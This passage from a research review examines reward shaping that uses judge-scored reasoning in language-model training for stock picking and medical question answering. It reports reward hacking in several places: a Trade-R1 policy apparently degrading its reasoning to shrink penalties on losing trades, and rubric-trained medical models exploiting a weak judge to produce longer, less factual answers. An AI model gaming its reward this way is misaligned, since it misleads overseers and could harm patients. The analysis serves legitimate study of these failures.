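Stock returns are a hard test for a reasoning filter because luck accounts for much of every return and no answer key shows which purchases were sound. In the main experiment, Trade-R1, Sun and colleagues trained a language model to pick stocks and used a judge's score of its reasoning to adjust the reward for each return. An earlier system, *Trading-R1* (2025), also applied GRPO to trading, with a reward that combined the structure of the analysis, its evidence and the decision. Sun and colleagues think outcomes still largely drive that system.

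### How Trade-R1 scores a decision

Each trading day, the model receives a summary of financial news, market data and comments from executives and analysts. The prompt also assigns it one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for struggling companies with new managers. In the paper's example, the model writes out its reasoning and then recommends up to five stocks.

The outcome r is the return on the chosen stocks over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300 (an index of large Chinese companies) and minus trading costs of 0.15% each way. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained with GRPO on Chinese stocks from July 2024 to June 2025, using eight rollouts per prompt. With 15 styles a day, a year provides about 3,600 prompts but only about 24 non-overlapping ten-day periods.

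The input averages nearly 30,000 tokens, which is too long for a judge to check reliably and cheaply. A program therefore finds the passages that mention each chosen stock. An embedding model, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, then keeps the passages most similar to what the policy wrote. The judge, a model called Doubao-seed-1.8, reads only these passages and gives three scores between 0 and 1:

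- factuality, or whether the evidence supports the reasoning
- deduction, or whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- consistency, or whether the decision fits the evidence.

The reasoning score s is the mean of the three. Retrieval shortened the judge's input to about 10,000 tokens and halved the time per evaluation.

None of the three scores directly measures completeness, and the retrieval step could make omissions harder to notice. A passage about a lost customer may have little in common with an argument for buying the stock, so the embedding model may not retrieve it. Averaging can also hide one very low score, as it can with step scores.

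One example in the paper shows why the deduction score matters. The assigned style was to look for distressed companies with new managers and falling debt, but the news for 13 August 2025 mentioned neither new managers nor debt. The model's reasoning includes several statements that this information is missing. It then treats good results as possible signs of a turnaround and recommends five companies with strong earnings or forecasts. The figures it cites are in the news, so a factual check would find little wrong, but nothing in the evidence shows that these companies fit the style.

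### Gains, losses and evasion

Sun and colleagues tested two rewards. The additive reward, which they call the Fixed-effect Semantic Reward, is r + 2s. The scaled reward, or Dynamic-effect Semantic Reward, multiplies the return by a factor that depends on the score:

$$R = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The table compares both with the plain product of return and score, for returns of 3% and −3%.

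| Return | Reasoning score | Plain product | Additive reward | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| +3 | 0.9 | +2.7 | +4.8 | +4.2 |
| −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.6 | −5.4 |
| −3 | 0.9 | −2.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 |

The plain product has the flaw described earlier, because raising the reasoning score from 0.2 to 0.9 on the losing trade lowers the reward by 2.1 points. Under the scaled reward, the same improvement adds 2.1 points whether the trade gains or loses.

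When Sun and colleagues trained a model with the plain product, its average score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. With the scaled reward, the average on losing trades was 0.966. They conclude that the first model had learned to reason badly in order to reduce its losses.

The policy writes its reasoning before the return is known, so it can evade the penalty only if it can partly predict which trades will lose. It might learn to do this from seeing similar market conditions repeatedly in training. If the expected return is zero, the plain product gives no incentive either way, because good reasoning raises the reward on gains as much as it lowers it on losses. The gap could also arise because badly reasoned trades lose more often. The high scores under the scaled reward can't rule this out, since nearly every response scored close to the maximum.

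### Returns and reasoning scores

Sun and colleagues tested the models on Chinese stocks from July to October 2025 and, without further training, on US stocks over the same months. The tables give means over five runs, with standard deviations for the returns and scores. The Sharpe ratio is average return, usually measured above a risk-free rate, divided by volatility.

Chinese stocks:

| Model | Return | Sharpe ratio | Reasoning score |
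|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 index | 17.91% | 3.31 | – |
| Untrained | 32.60% ± 2.62 | 2.79 | 0.897 ± 0.166 |
| Returns only | 37.62% ± 1.77 | 3.03 | 0.437 ± 0.354 |
| Additive reward | 39.38% ± 1.19 | 3.07 | 0.956 ± 0.098 |
| Scaled reward | 37.76% ± 1.65 | 3.04 | 0.974 ± 0.060 |

US stocks:

| Model | Return | Sharpe ratio | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 10.43% | 2.42 | – |
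| Untrained | 16.90% ± 4.01 | 2.18 | 0.774 ± 0.284 |
| Returns only | 12.63% ± 1.23 | 1.71 | 0.659 ± 0.353 |
| Additive reward | 11.40% ± 2.75 | 1.47 | 0.758 ± 0.312 |
| Scaled reward | 15.34% ± 4.29 | 1.95 | 0.777 ± 0.308 |

The clearest result is that the model's reasoning got worse when it trained on returns alone. In China, the reasoning score fell from 0.897 to 0.437, and the rate of hallucinations, or invented claims, rose from 0.019 to 0.225. Both filtered rewards prevented this decline.

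The filter made much less difference to returns. In China, the model trained on returns alone and the model trained with the scaled reward earned almost the same, although their reasoning scores differed by more than half the scale. In the US, the scaled reward led by 2.71 percentage points, but this could easily be chance, because with five runs of each and these standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points.

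Sun and colleagues' untrained model earned more in the US than any of their trained ones, and its reasoning score there, 0.774, was nearly the same as the 0.777 of the model trained with the scaled reward. For US stocks, the filter appears to have limited the harm done by training on Chinese returns, but it did not make the model better at picking stocks than it was before training.

The Chinese index also had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of the models. Its largest fall from a peak was 4.15%, compared with 12.04% for the model trained with the scaled reward, so the models earned more partly by taking more risk. Four months is too short to rank them confidently by Sharpe ratio. If the ratios are annualised, as their size suggests, each has a sampling error of about 1.7, though comparisons between portfolios that rise and fall together are more precise.

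The standard deviations don't capture this uncertainty because they reflect only how much the results vary with random choices in training and sampling. All five training runs used the same four months of prices. Those months contain only about eight separate ten-day periods, and both indices rose over that time.

Pan and Liew (2026), in *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, show how misleading it can be to test a model only in rising markets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on worked answers to trading questions instead of on returns, then tested it on 150 historical episodes of 25 trading days. In rising episodes it gained 43.66% on average, about four times the 10.52% gained by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In falling episodes it lost 21.67%, while GPT-5.1 gained 9.81%.

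The reasoning scores also need caution, because the filtered models were trained to raise the same kind of score. A high score shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that an independent expert would prefer the reasoning. Oddly, two larger models scored far below the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen in the results for China, with Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.543 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.575. The score may partly reflect how much of its reasoning each model displays, or how closely its style matches what the judge scores highly.

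A further experiment suggests that training with an inaccurate judge can be worse than training without one. Sun and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that read the full input instead of the retrieved passages. The resulting model returned 26.45% in China, with a standard deviation of 0.79. That is about 11 percentage points less than models trained with the retrieval-based judge or on returns alone, and 6 points less than the model without training.

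### The argument that filtering reduces noise

Sun and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer the scaled reward. They write the return as

$$r = r^* + \xi$$

where r* is the value that the reasoning justifies and ξ is luck. Suppose a trade makes money purely by luck, and its reasoning scores close to 0. The scaled reward multiplies the return by 0.5, so the variance that this trade adds to the update falls to a quarter. Good reasoning on a profitable trade gets a multiplier of up to 1.5. The paper concludes that the reward suppresses noise and amplifies signal.

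GRPO undoes part of this scaling. If two rollouts return 4% and 2% and both have a score of 0, the scaled rewards are 2 and 1. The GRPO advantages are still +1 and −1, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor doesn't change them. So when every rollout in a group makes money, or every one loses it, the scores affect the advantages only if they differ. In a group with both gains and losses, even a shared score can change the advantages, because it scales gains and losses by different factors.

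The argument also depends on lucky trades receiving low scores, which the paper doesn't demonstrate. The judge compares the evidence, reasoning and decision, but not the return. If a stock bought for well-argued reasons rises because of an unexpected takeover, the judge should score the trade highly, and the scaled reward then magnifies the effect of luck.

Finally, the paper's calculation covers only profits. On a loss with a score of 0, the multiplier is 2, which quadruples the variance. If gains and losses of each size are equally likely, the average squared reward is

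$$E[R^2] = \left(1.5625 + (s-0.75)^2\right)E[r^2]$$

This is at least 1.56 times the average squared return at every score, so the reward is noisier than the return by the paper's measure. But GRPO would cancel any part of the increase that is common to a group, so the variance argument doesn't settle whether the scaled reward makes training noisier.

### A hidden bonus for volatile stocks

The scaled reward has another property that Sun and colleagues do not discuss. The derivation here is the author's own. For gains and losses alike, the formula is equivalent to

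$$R = 1.25\,r + (s-0.75)\,|r|$$

where |r| is the size of the return regardless of its sign. For a gain, |r| equals r, and the right-hand side becomes r(0.5 + s). For a loss, |r| equals −r, and it becomes r(2 − s).

Now suppose the return is pure noise, symmetric around zero. The first term averages zero, which leaves

$$E[R] = (s-0.75)\,E|r|$$

A pick with no expected profit therefore gets a positive average reward if its reasoning scores above 0.75, and that reward grows with the stock's volatility. If the reasoning scores below 0.75, the average reward is negative, but closer to zero for less volatile stocks.

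Suppose two stock picks both score 0.95 and have an expected excess return of zero, but over ten days one typically moves by 2% in either direction and the other by 8%. Their average rewards are 0.4 and 1.6, respectively, and GRPO doesn't remove this difference when both picks are in the same group. The more volatile stock would still earn the same average reward as the calmer one if its expected return were −0.96%, so the policy could learn to accept an expected loss of nearly 1% for the sake of larger swings.

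The untrained model already averaged 0.897 in China, so most of its picks probably qualified for this bonus from the start. The results neither confirm nor rule out an effect. In China, the maximum fall was 12.04% with the scaled reward and 10.86% with returns alone, but it was also 11.97% with the additive reward, which has no such bonus. In the US, the model trained with the scaled reward had the smallest maximum fall of the three trained models.

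A small change to the formula removes the problem. *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Trade-R1, trains a model to choose statistical signals for ranking stocks. A judge checks the reasoning for faults such as contradictions and invented content. The adjusted return is r − |r|P, where P is a penalty between 0 and 1 for these faults. If s is 1 − P, this multiplies gains by s and losses by 2 − s. When returns are symmetric noise around zero, the average adjusted return is −(1 − s)E|r|. Volatility therefore lowers the policy's average reward unless the reasoning is perfect, in which case it has no effect.

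In the additive reward, the relative weight of the judge's score depends on the unit of r. If r is in percentage points, raising the score from 0.2 to 0.9 counts as much as 1.4 percentage points of return. If r is a fraction, so that a 3% gain is 0.03, the same improvement counts as much as 140 percentage points, and the judge's score determines almost all of the reward. Sun and colleagues do not state the unit, but they say they chose the factor of 2 to balance the two magnitudes, which suggests percentage points. Jiang and colleagues multiply excess returns by 100 in a similar reward, which also suggests percentage points. The unit does not matter for the scaled reward, because changing it multiplies every reward in a group by the same factor, which GRPO cancels.

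### Whether better reasoning earns more

A filter can improve returns only if better-scored reasoning tends to go with better decisions. In Trade-R1's Chinese test, returns were almost the same despite a huge difference in scores. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) examined the relationship directly.

Several copies of GPT-5 mini with different roles, such as analysing company value or managing risk, proposed portfolios, criticised each other and revised. Each portfolio lasted a quarter, and the data ran from late 2021 to 2025. GPT-5 scored the arguments on logical validity, support from evidence, attention to alternatives and causal reasoning.

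Across 210 runs, the average reasoning score had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio (p = 0.29) and 0.03 with total return. Each scenario had runs with and without an intervention in the debate, and changes in reasoning between these paired runs did not predict changes in performance.

Huang and colleagues suggest that their score measures whether an argument is coherent, not whether its conclusion is true. Holding cash, for example, is easy to defend but seldom earns the most. The agents also used only public information, which prices may already reflect. They held their portfolios for a whole quarter, so careful reasoning about when to trade could not help them.

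The result is weaker evidence against filters than it may seem, because the reasoning scores ranged only from 0.73 to 0.88 (standard deviation 0.023), and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect. Taken at face value, the correlation of 0.07 means that a score 0.1 higher goes with a Sharpe ratio about 0.5 higher, which would be a large improvement. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.5 to +1.5. Even this interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the runs were independent, when there were only 35 market scenarios, each used six times.

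Experiments that deliberately changed the agents' reasoning provide more direct evidence. Detailed prompts raised the average reasoning score from about 0.72 to 0.84. The portfolios' Sharpe ratio, averaged over three agents, was 0.99 with basic prompts and 1.04 with the most detailed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Making agents repair weak causal arguments raised their reasoning scores, but the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.09, which could also be chance. Huang and colleagues point out that the agent studying price patterns scored badly on causal reasoning because such patterns have no clear causal explanation, even when they are useful.

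None of these models trained on the scores. The experiment also compared arguments that were nearly all competent, whereas a filter can choose among rollouts of very uneven quality, including some with invented facts. The experiment suggests that improving a decent argument has little financial value, but it provides much less evidence about the value of rejecting an argument based on an invented fact, such as a made-up takeover.

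Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, varied the amount of reasoning instead of its quality. Three models, from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families, ranked 100 US stocks on each of 241 days in 2024, using numerical data, news, or news with company names and other identifying details removed. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest for five days, with trading costs included.

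In nine comparisons over the year, a low level of reasoning never reliably improved returns over the minimum level. The largest estimated gain was 0.06 percentage points a day, for DeepSeek with numerical data, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.20. Chen and Wang also repeated the test three times on 48 of the dates. In these repetitions, reasoning lowered DeepSeek's return on masked news by 0.09 points a day, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.16. The effect on GPT's returns from the same news was positive in one repetition and negative in the other two.

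These intervals are wide enough to include useful gains, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is worthless. GPT also did very little reasoning in the test. It used about 371,000 reasoning tokens across the whole study, or roughly 92 for each task at the low setting, and each task involved 25 stocks. The amount of reasoning is also a poor measure of its soundness, since a longer response may only elaborate a bad argument. Still, the study is a reason for developers not to assume that more careful-looking analysis will improve results enough to justify the extra computation.

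### A gate based on labelled events

A trading system can also check part of the reasoning against expert labels, which provide some information independent of the returns. *Janus-Q* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chinese financial news. Six finance professionals sorted the events reported in its 62,400 articles into ten types. The model reads an article, names the type of event and predicts how far the stock will move beyond what the market and similar stocks would explain.

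The reward has several parts, which depend on one another:

1. If the model predicts the opposite direction from the actual movement, it receives a penalty and nothing from the other parts.
2. Otherwise, it earns rewards for naming the right type of event, for trading profit and for predicting the size of the movement accurately.
3. If the event type is wrong, the reward multiplies the trading profit or loss by a factor below 1.
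4. A small process reward checks that the required sections are present, and penalises long responses and excessive self-questioning.

The event type is a useful check because an expert can establish it without knowing what the stock did later. But the direction gate takes priority and treats the market's movement as the correct answer. If a model correctly identifies a serious lawsuit and predicts a fall, but the stock rises because of an unrelated rumour, the model gets no credit for understanding the news. A gated bonus has the same problem when outcomes are noisy. The discount is also flawed because it shrinks losses along with profits. When a trade passes the gate but loses money after costs, misidentifying the event reduces the loss, although a separate penalty for the wrong type discourages this.

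On news from November 2024 to early February 2025, the full system predicted the direction correctly 58.7% of the time and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.31. Supervised training without GRPO gave 54.6% and 1.13. Removing the event-type reward lowered the Sharpe ratio to 1.21 and left direction accuracy nearly unchanged at 58.2%. Li and colleagues don't report the spread of these figures, and the test covered about three months, so the smaller differences may be noise. They also tested removing the direction, size and profit rewards, but not the process reward, so the results don't show whether checking the written reasoning helped.

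### Hindsight from pretraining

A language model's pretraining text can include news published after a historical trade, so an apparently good forecast may be recall of the outcome. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias because the information is stored in the model's parameters, not in the prompt. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the extreme example of Kodak, whose stock rose about 318% in a day after the company announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. A model trained on reports of that rise could recommend the stock from the loan headline alone and then write a plausible analysis.

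When returns are also the training reward, hindsight affects what the policy learns as well as inflating test results. If some rollouts choose stocks that the policy remembers doing well, GRPO reinforces whatever produced those choices, which may be recall. The written reasons can be accurate but unrelated to the decision. A judge would catch an invented fact, but it would not detect that the policy chose a stock from memory if the written argument was well supported.

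Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Removing names and dates makes events harder to recognise, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* warns that subtler cues remain.
- Testing only on events after the model's training data end removes the bias completely, but leaves a short period and weak statistics.
- *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate models from scratch on text up to a given year, with about 100 billion tokens for each. Text written after a model's cutoff becomes steadily harder for it to predict, which suggests that the restriction works.
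- Li, Wang and Ma adjust the model's output as it writes, to weaken the influence of memorised outcomes. Across 11 models, this raised the correlation between performance on older data and on data after the cutoff from 0.779 to 0.846.

Sun and colleagues' test is so short because they limited it to months after the policy's knowledge cutoff. This limit protects the test better than the training, because the training period began in July 2024 and the policy may have read about some of it. The judge's pretraining may also have covered those months, which would let luck affect the reasoning score, as described earlier.

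Chen and Wang's models have the same problem, since they date from well after 2024. Masking reduced the cues, but the models may still have remembered the events. Even so, 13 of the 18 portfolios at the two lowest reasoning levels lost money on average after costs, so any hindsight didn't help much.

Many trading studies don't report even basic precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems tested in simulated or live trading. Researchers reported splitting the data chronologically for only 50 of them, and including trading costs for 47.

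### Many models with the same arguments

If developers train against similar judges, their models may favour similar arguments and so buy the same stocks. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model trade in a simulated prediction market on questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula that Kohli applied to judges, the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single model.

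Training on preferences between responses was the main cause, raising the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised it only to 0.83, a change within the margin of error. A judge-based filter may behave more like the preference training, because it also rewards the kind of response that one evaluator likes. Begin and colleagues did not test this, and their questions had fixed answers, unlike a forecast of a stock's return.

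Trading agents show signs of the same convergence. In one of Huang and colleagues' scenarios, three different assignments of language models to roles produced identical portfolios. Limiting how far the agents could move towards each other during revision raised the average Sharpe ratio by 0.14 (p = 0.028). This was the only intervention that significantly improved risk-adjusted returns, and it worked by preserving disagreement. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a simulation in which models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced stocks together, and more capable models acted more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that such shared behaviour leaves a risk that investors cannot remove by diversifying.

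Convergence could also make returns a weaker check on the filter. A single small policy cannot raise a stock's price by arguing for it, but if many firms' models accept the same argument, their combined purchases might raise the price for the ten days that determine the reward. Training would then reinforce the argument because it was popular, and the returns would appear to confirm the judge's opinion until the buying stopped.

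## Training on clinical answers and patient outcomes in medicine

The five studies in this section use exam questions, published cases, rubrics and simulated patients. None trains on the outcomes of real patients, with or without a reasoning filter. A trainer can score every decision a model makes about a stock, because the stock's return is on record whether or not the model recommended buying it, but a patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received.

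### What medical labels record

The numerical examples in this part are the author's own and use invented rates.

Exam answers are the cleanest medical labels, but a model can guess them. Suppose sound reasoning finds the right option 90% of the time. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so J is 0.65. If superficial clues rule out two of the options, guessing succeeds half the time and J falls to 0.40, which is still far higher than in the stock examples.

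Diagnosis codes can be wrong in ways that a model learns to copy. For example, a doctor might enter a code for pneumonia on admission, and the code might stay in the record even after a scan reveals a blood clot. A rollout that interprets the scan correctly then gets no reward, while one that repeats the admission note gets the full reward.

Patient outcomes depend partly on luck, and they don't show what would have happened under a different treatment. Suppose a patient has an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. Over the next year, a blood thinner would lower the risk of a stroke from 8% to 3% and raise the risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%. If the two events are equally harmful, prescribing the drug is the sound choice. The doctor prescribes it, but the patient has a serious bleed. Nobody can know whether the same patient would have had a stroke without the drug.

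Now suppose that two rollouts recommend the drug and two advise against it. The trainer has an outcome only for the first two. If the trainer assumes the alternative would have gone better, and so gives the first two a reward of 0 and the others 1, the sound choice gets an advantage of −1 and the unsound one gets +1. Giving all four a reward of 0 makes every advantage 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

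The trainer could compare this patient with others who did not take the drug, but doctors had reasons for treating them differently. Suppose doctors give a strong treatment mainly to the sickest of 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Deaths with the treatment | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 135 of 450 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 3 of 50 (6%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All | 138 of 500 (27.6%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |

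The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, but overall, treated patients die about twice as often as untreated ones. If the records leave out severity, perhaps because the doctor judged it from the patient's appearance, a model trained on survival will learn to withhold the treatment.

For example, a trainer might reward a recommendation if it matches what the doctor did and the patient survived. Over these patients, always recommending treatment would earn 362 rewards and always withholding it would earn 435. Adding severity to the records doesn't fully solve the problem. For mildly ill patients, withholding treatment would earn 405 rewards and recommending it only 47, because doctors seldom treated them. The policy would copy the doctors even though treating these patients would prevent four deaths per hundred. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to patients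 whose doctors made the less common choice, but only if the records contain whatever influenced the doctors' decisions.

A reasoning filter can help if the judge has outside evidence, such as the results of a randomised trial. If the judge passes 80% of recommendations to treat and 40% of recommendations to withhold, whether or not the patient survived, the rewards become about 290 for treating and 174 for withholding. The policy then learns to treat, but all the useful information comes from the judge, since the outcomes alone favour withholding. A judge with only the records cannot correct for the missing severity.

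### Comparing reasoning with an evidence graph

Exam questions avoid the missing comparison because each has a fixed answer. Researchers have therefore focused on making the reasoning behind the answer more reliable. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing each response with a graph of the evidence that leads to the diagnosis.

The researchers built graphs for about 10,000 difficult cases. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote an explanation for each case, and the researchers kept it only if it reached the right answer. Three other models broke the explanation into short statements, such as "biopsy confirms cancer", and a statement entered the graph if at least two of the models extracted it. A program then worked backwards from the answer, keeping only the statements that led to it and removing shortcuts that skipped a step.

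During GRPO, a language model extracts the same kind of statements from each response. The reasoning score is a weighted sum of three measures:

- Coverage is the average similarity between each concept in the reference graph and the closest concept in the response.
- Structural correctness is the share of the reference statements that appear in the response.
- Chain completeness is the share of the reference statements that appear in the response and connect to one another in a single group.

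If a response includes four of five reference statements, but only three of them connect, it scores 0.8 for structure and 0.6 for completeness. The full reward combines the reasoning score with binary rewards for the correct answer and format, so the reasoning score supplements the exam answer and does not filter or replace it.

All three measures count how much of the reference appears in the response, and none penalizes additional false statements. A response could therefore include the expected evidence, add an incorrect explanation and keep the same reasoning score.

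Mu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning rewritten from the graphs, then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 71.96% to 75.41% on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and from 28.65% to 31.55% on MedCase, which asks for open-ended diagnoses. On three benchmarks outside the training distribution, average accuracy was 53.45% for the original Llama model, 61.93% after fine-tuning and 64.09% after reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without the reasoning reward added very little.

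AlphaMed-8B, which other researchers trained from the same Llama model using only outcome rewards, also scored 75.41% on MedQA. But when three language models graded the reasoning behind correct answers, AlphaMed scored 0.98 for logical coherence, while MedCEG averaged 8.64 across five criteria. Human experts' scores were within half a point of the automated ones in 73.6% of the cases they checked. Models with equal exam scores can therefore differ widely in the quality of their written reasoning, at least as these judges measure it.

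### Scoring each stage of evidence-based practice

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores how a model uses evidence, without a reference argument for each case. The model can search medical articles, textbooks and guidelines before answering. The rubric follows the stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision.

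Clinicians helped write the initial criteria. The researchers then used 300 sample responses to merge, rewrite or remove criteria, reducing the list from 26 to 15. A medical expert edited the result. A judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, grades each step only on the stages that apply to it. For example, it grades the decision to run a search under acquiring evidence but not under assessing the final decision. Each step is then compared with other steps that followed similar evidence.

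The advantage of step k in rollout i is

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^O + 0.05\,A_{i,k}^P$$

where A^O comes from the exam answer and A^P from the rubric. FaithMed normalises the two signals before combining them, so the rubric's weight stays small even when every answer in a group is wrong, unlike in the blended reward that Ye and colleagues tested.

Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on four sets of medical questions and tested them on seven:

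| Reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Exam answer and one rubric score per response | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Exam answer and rubric scores per step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The rubric helped much more when each step was scored separately. Without step scores, an early search receives credit or blame for later steps, such as the model's appraisal of the evidence. More than half of the larger model's gain over answer-only training came from one benchmark of medical calculations, where its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples from DeepSeek-R1, step scores added only 1.1 and 2.1 points. Like MedCEG's graph score, the rubric supplements the exam answer, and steps in a wrong response can still receive credit.

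### Verifiers that look up medical sources

A judge model that relies only on what it learned in training may accept a plausible medical error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier called Med-TIV to search PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, several times if needed, before returning a verdict on a response. Each round of training used 20,000 labeled reasoning samples, and the verifier earned a reward only when its verdict matched the label.

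These experiments used Med-TIV to filter answers at inference time, not to train a policy. Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to 32 responses to each question, the verifier discarded those it judged wrong, and a vote among the rest decided the answer. Accuracy on MedQA was 60.96% with a single response, 66.38% with an unfiltered vote and 75.26% with the filtered vote. Weighting the votes by the verifier's confidence gave 75.02%, so discarding responses outright did no harm here, unlike in the mathematics experiments by Liao and colleagues.

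The filter added much less for a stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B, with which the ordinary vote scored 75.26% and the filtered vote 75.96%. Looking up sources also accounted for only a small part of the benefit. In a separate comparison using the 7B model, a verifier trained without search raised accuracy to 69.60%, and one trained with search raised it to 70.54%. These results show that the verifier can select better answers from a fixed model, but not how accurate it would remain if its verdicts were used to train a policy.

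### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a rubric score completely replaces the outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. One run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. On responses from the model before this training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 82.9% of the criteria, and the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92.1%.

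Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Using the weak judge to train policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced a similar rise.

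The harm also appeared on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by physicians. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

In about a third of the wrong credits, the response met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In another third, the judge credited something the response had not stated. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

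A response can get the wrong score because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. Suppose a criterion requires a response to tell the patient to stop a drug and arrange a kidney test. If the response mentions only stopping the drug and the judge gives credit, a better judge would correct the error. But if the response includes both instructions and also falsely claims that the drug is safe in pregnancy, and no criterion covers that claim, a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can still give full marks. Correcting this error requires changing the rubric.

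To check for flawed rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

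The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation for the decline. About 90% of the weight went to rewarding responses for including something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content. Responses became longer and contained more false claims as training continued. The researchers did not retrain with differently weighted rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each setting only once and relied on language models for the final comparison, and these models may share preferences that doctors do not.

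Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect when the panel's score peaks without using the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. In every run, this drop in probability was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's score peaked.

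### Rewarding the questions a model asks

A rubric for written answers can reward a model for describing careful work it never did. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, instead reward a model for gathering information before it acts. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on simulated patients whose true condition is stored in the program. At each turn, the model either requests a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or commits to an action.

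The outcome reward is the value U of the action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each of the n questions. The researchers compared this with a reward that includes credit for reducing uncertainty:

$$R = U - 0.03n + \lambda(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the patient's condition. The paper calculates this credit for each question, but the reductions in entropy add up to the total in the formula. Since GRPO gives the whole dialogue one advantage, the credit rewards the model for being well informed when it acts and does not single out the most useful question.

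The main test involved patients with chest or abdominal pain. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model. "Near-best results" is the share of moderately ill patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best achievable reward.

| Training | Average reward | Near-best results | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
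| Outcome and information credit | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |

All rewards in the table exclude the information credit. The optimal strategy asks roughly 3.9 questions, so outcome-only training raised the average reward but moved the model further from that strategy. In one simulated emergency, the optimal strategy gathers four findings and then starts emergency treatment. The outcome-only model most often asked one question and admitted the patient without that treatment.

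The average rewards of individual runs overlapped, so the strongest evidence for the information credit is the improvement for moderately ill patients. Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, too few to show that the method makes emergencies safer.

Results on the other tasks were less encouraging. For prescription refill requests, the researchers first taught the model a careful procedure by supervised training, but reinforcement learning then lowered its average reward on high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032 with outcomes only and to 0.043 with information credit. In a drug-dosing task, the optimum was about 2.8 questions per patient. The model asked 1.2 with a λ of 0.03, 2.7 with a λ of 0.1, and 4.1 with a λ of 0.2. Although a λ of 0.1 came close to the optimum, its average reward was slightly lower than with outcomes only. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

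The experiments support rewarding procedure in some tasks, since training on even an exact outcome can lead a model to stop investigating too soon. They do not test a filter on noisy patient outcomes. The simulator provides the probabilities needed to calculate the information credit, and its reward is not subject to the luck that affects real recoveries.

### Documentation, unusual diagnoses and gaps in guidelines

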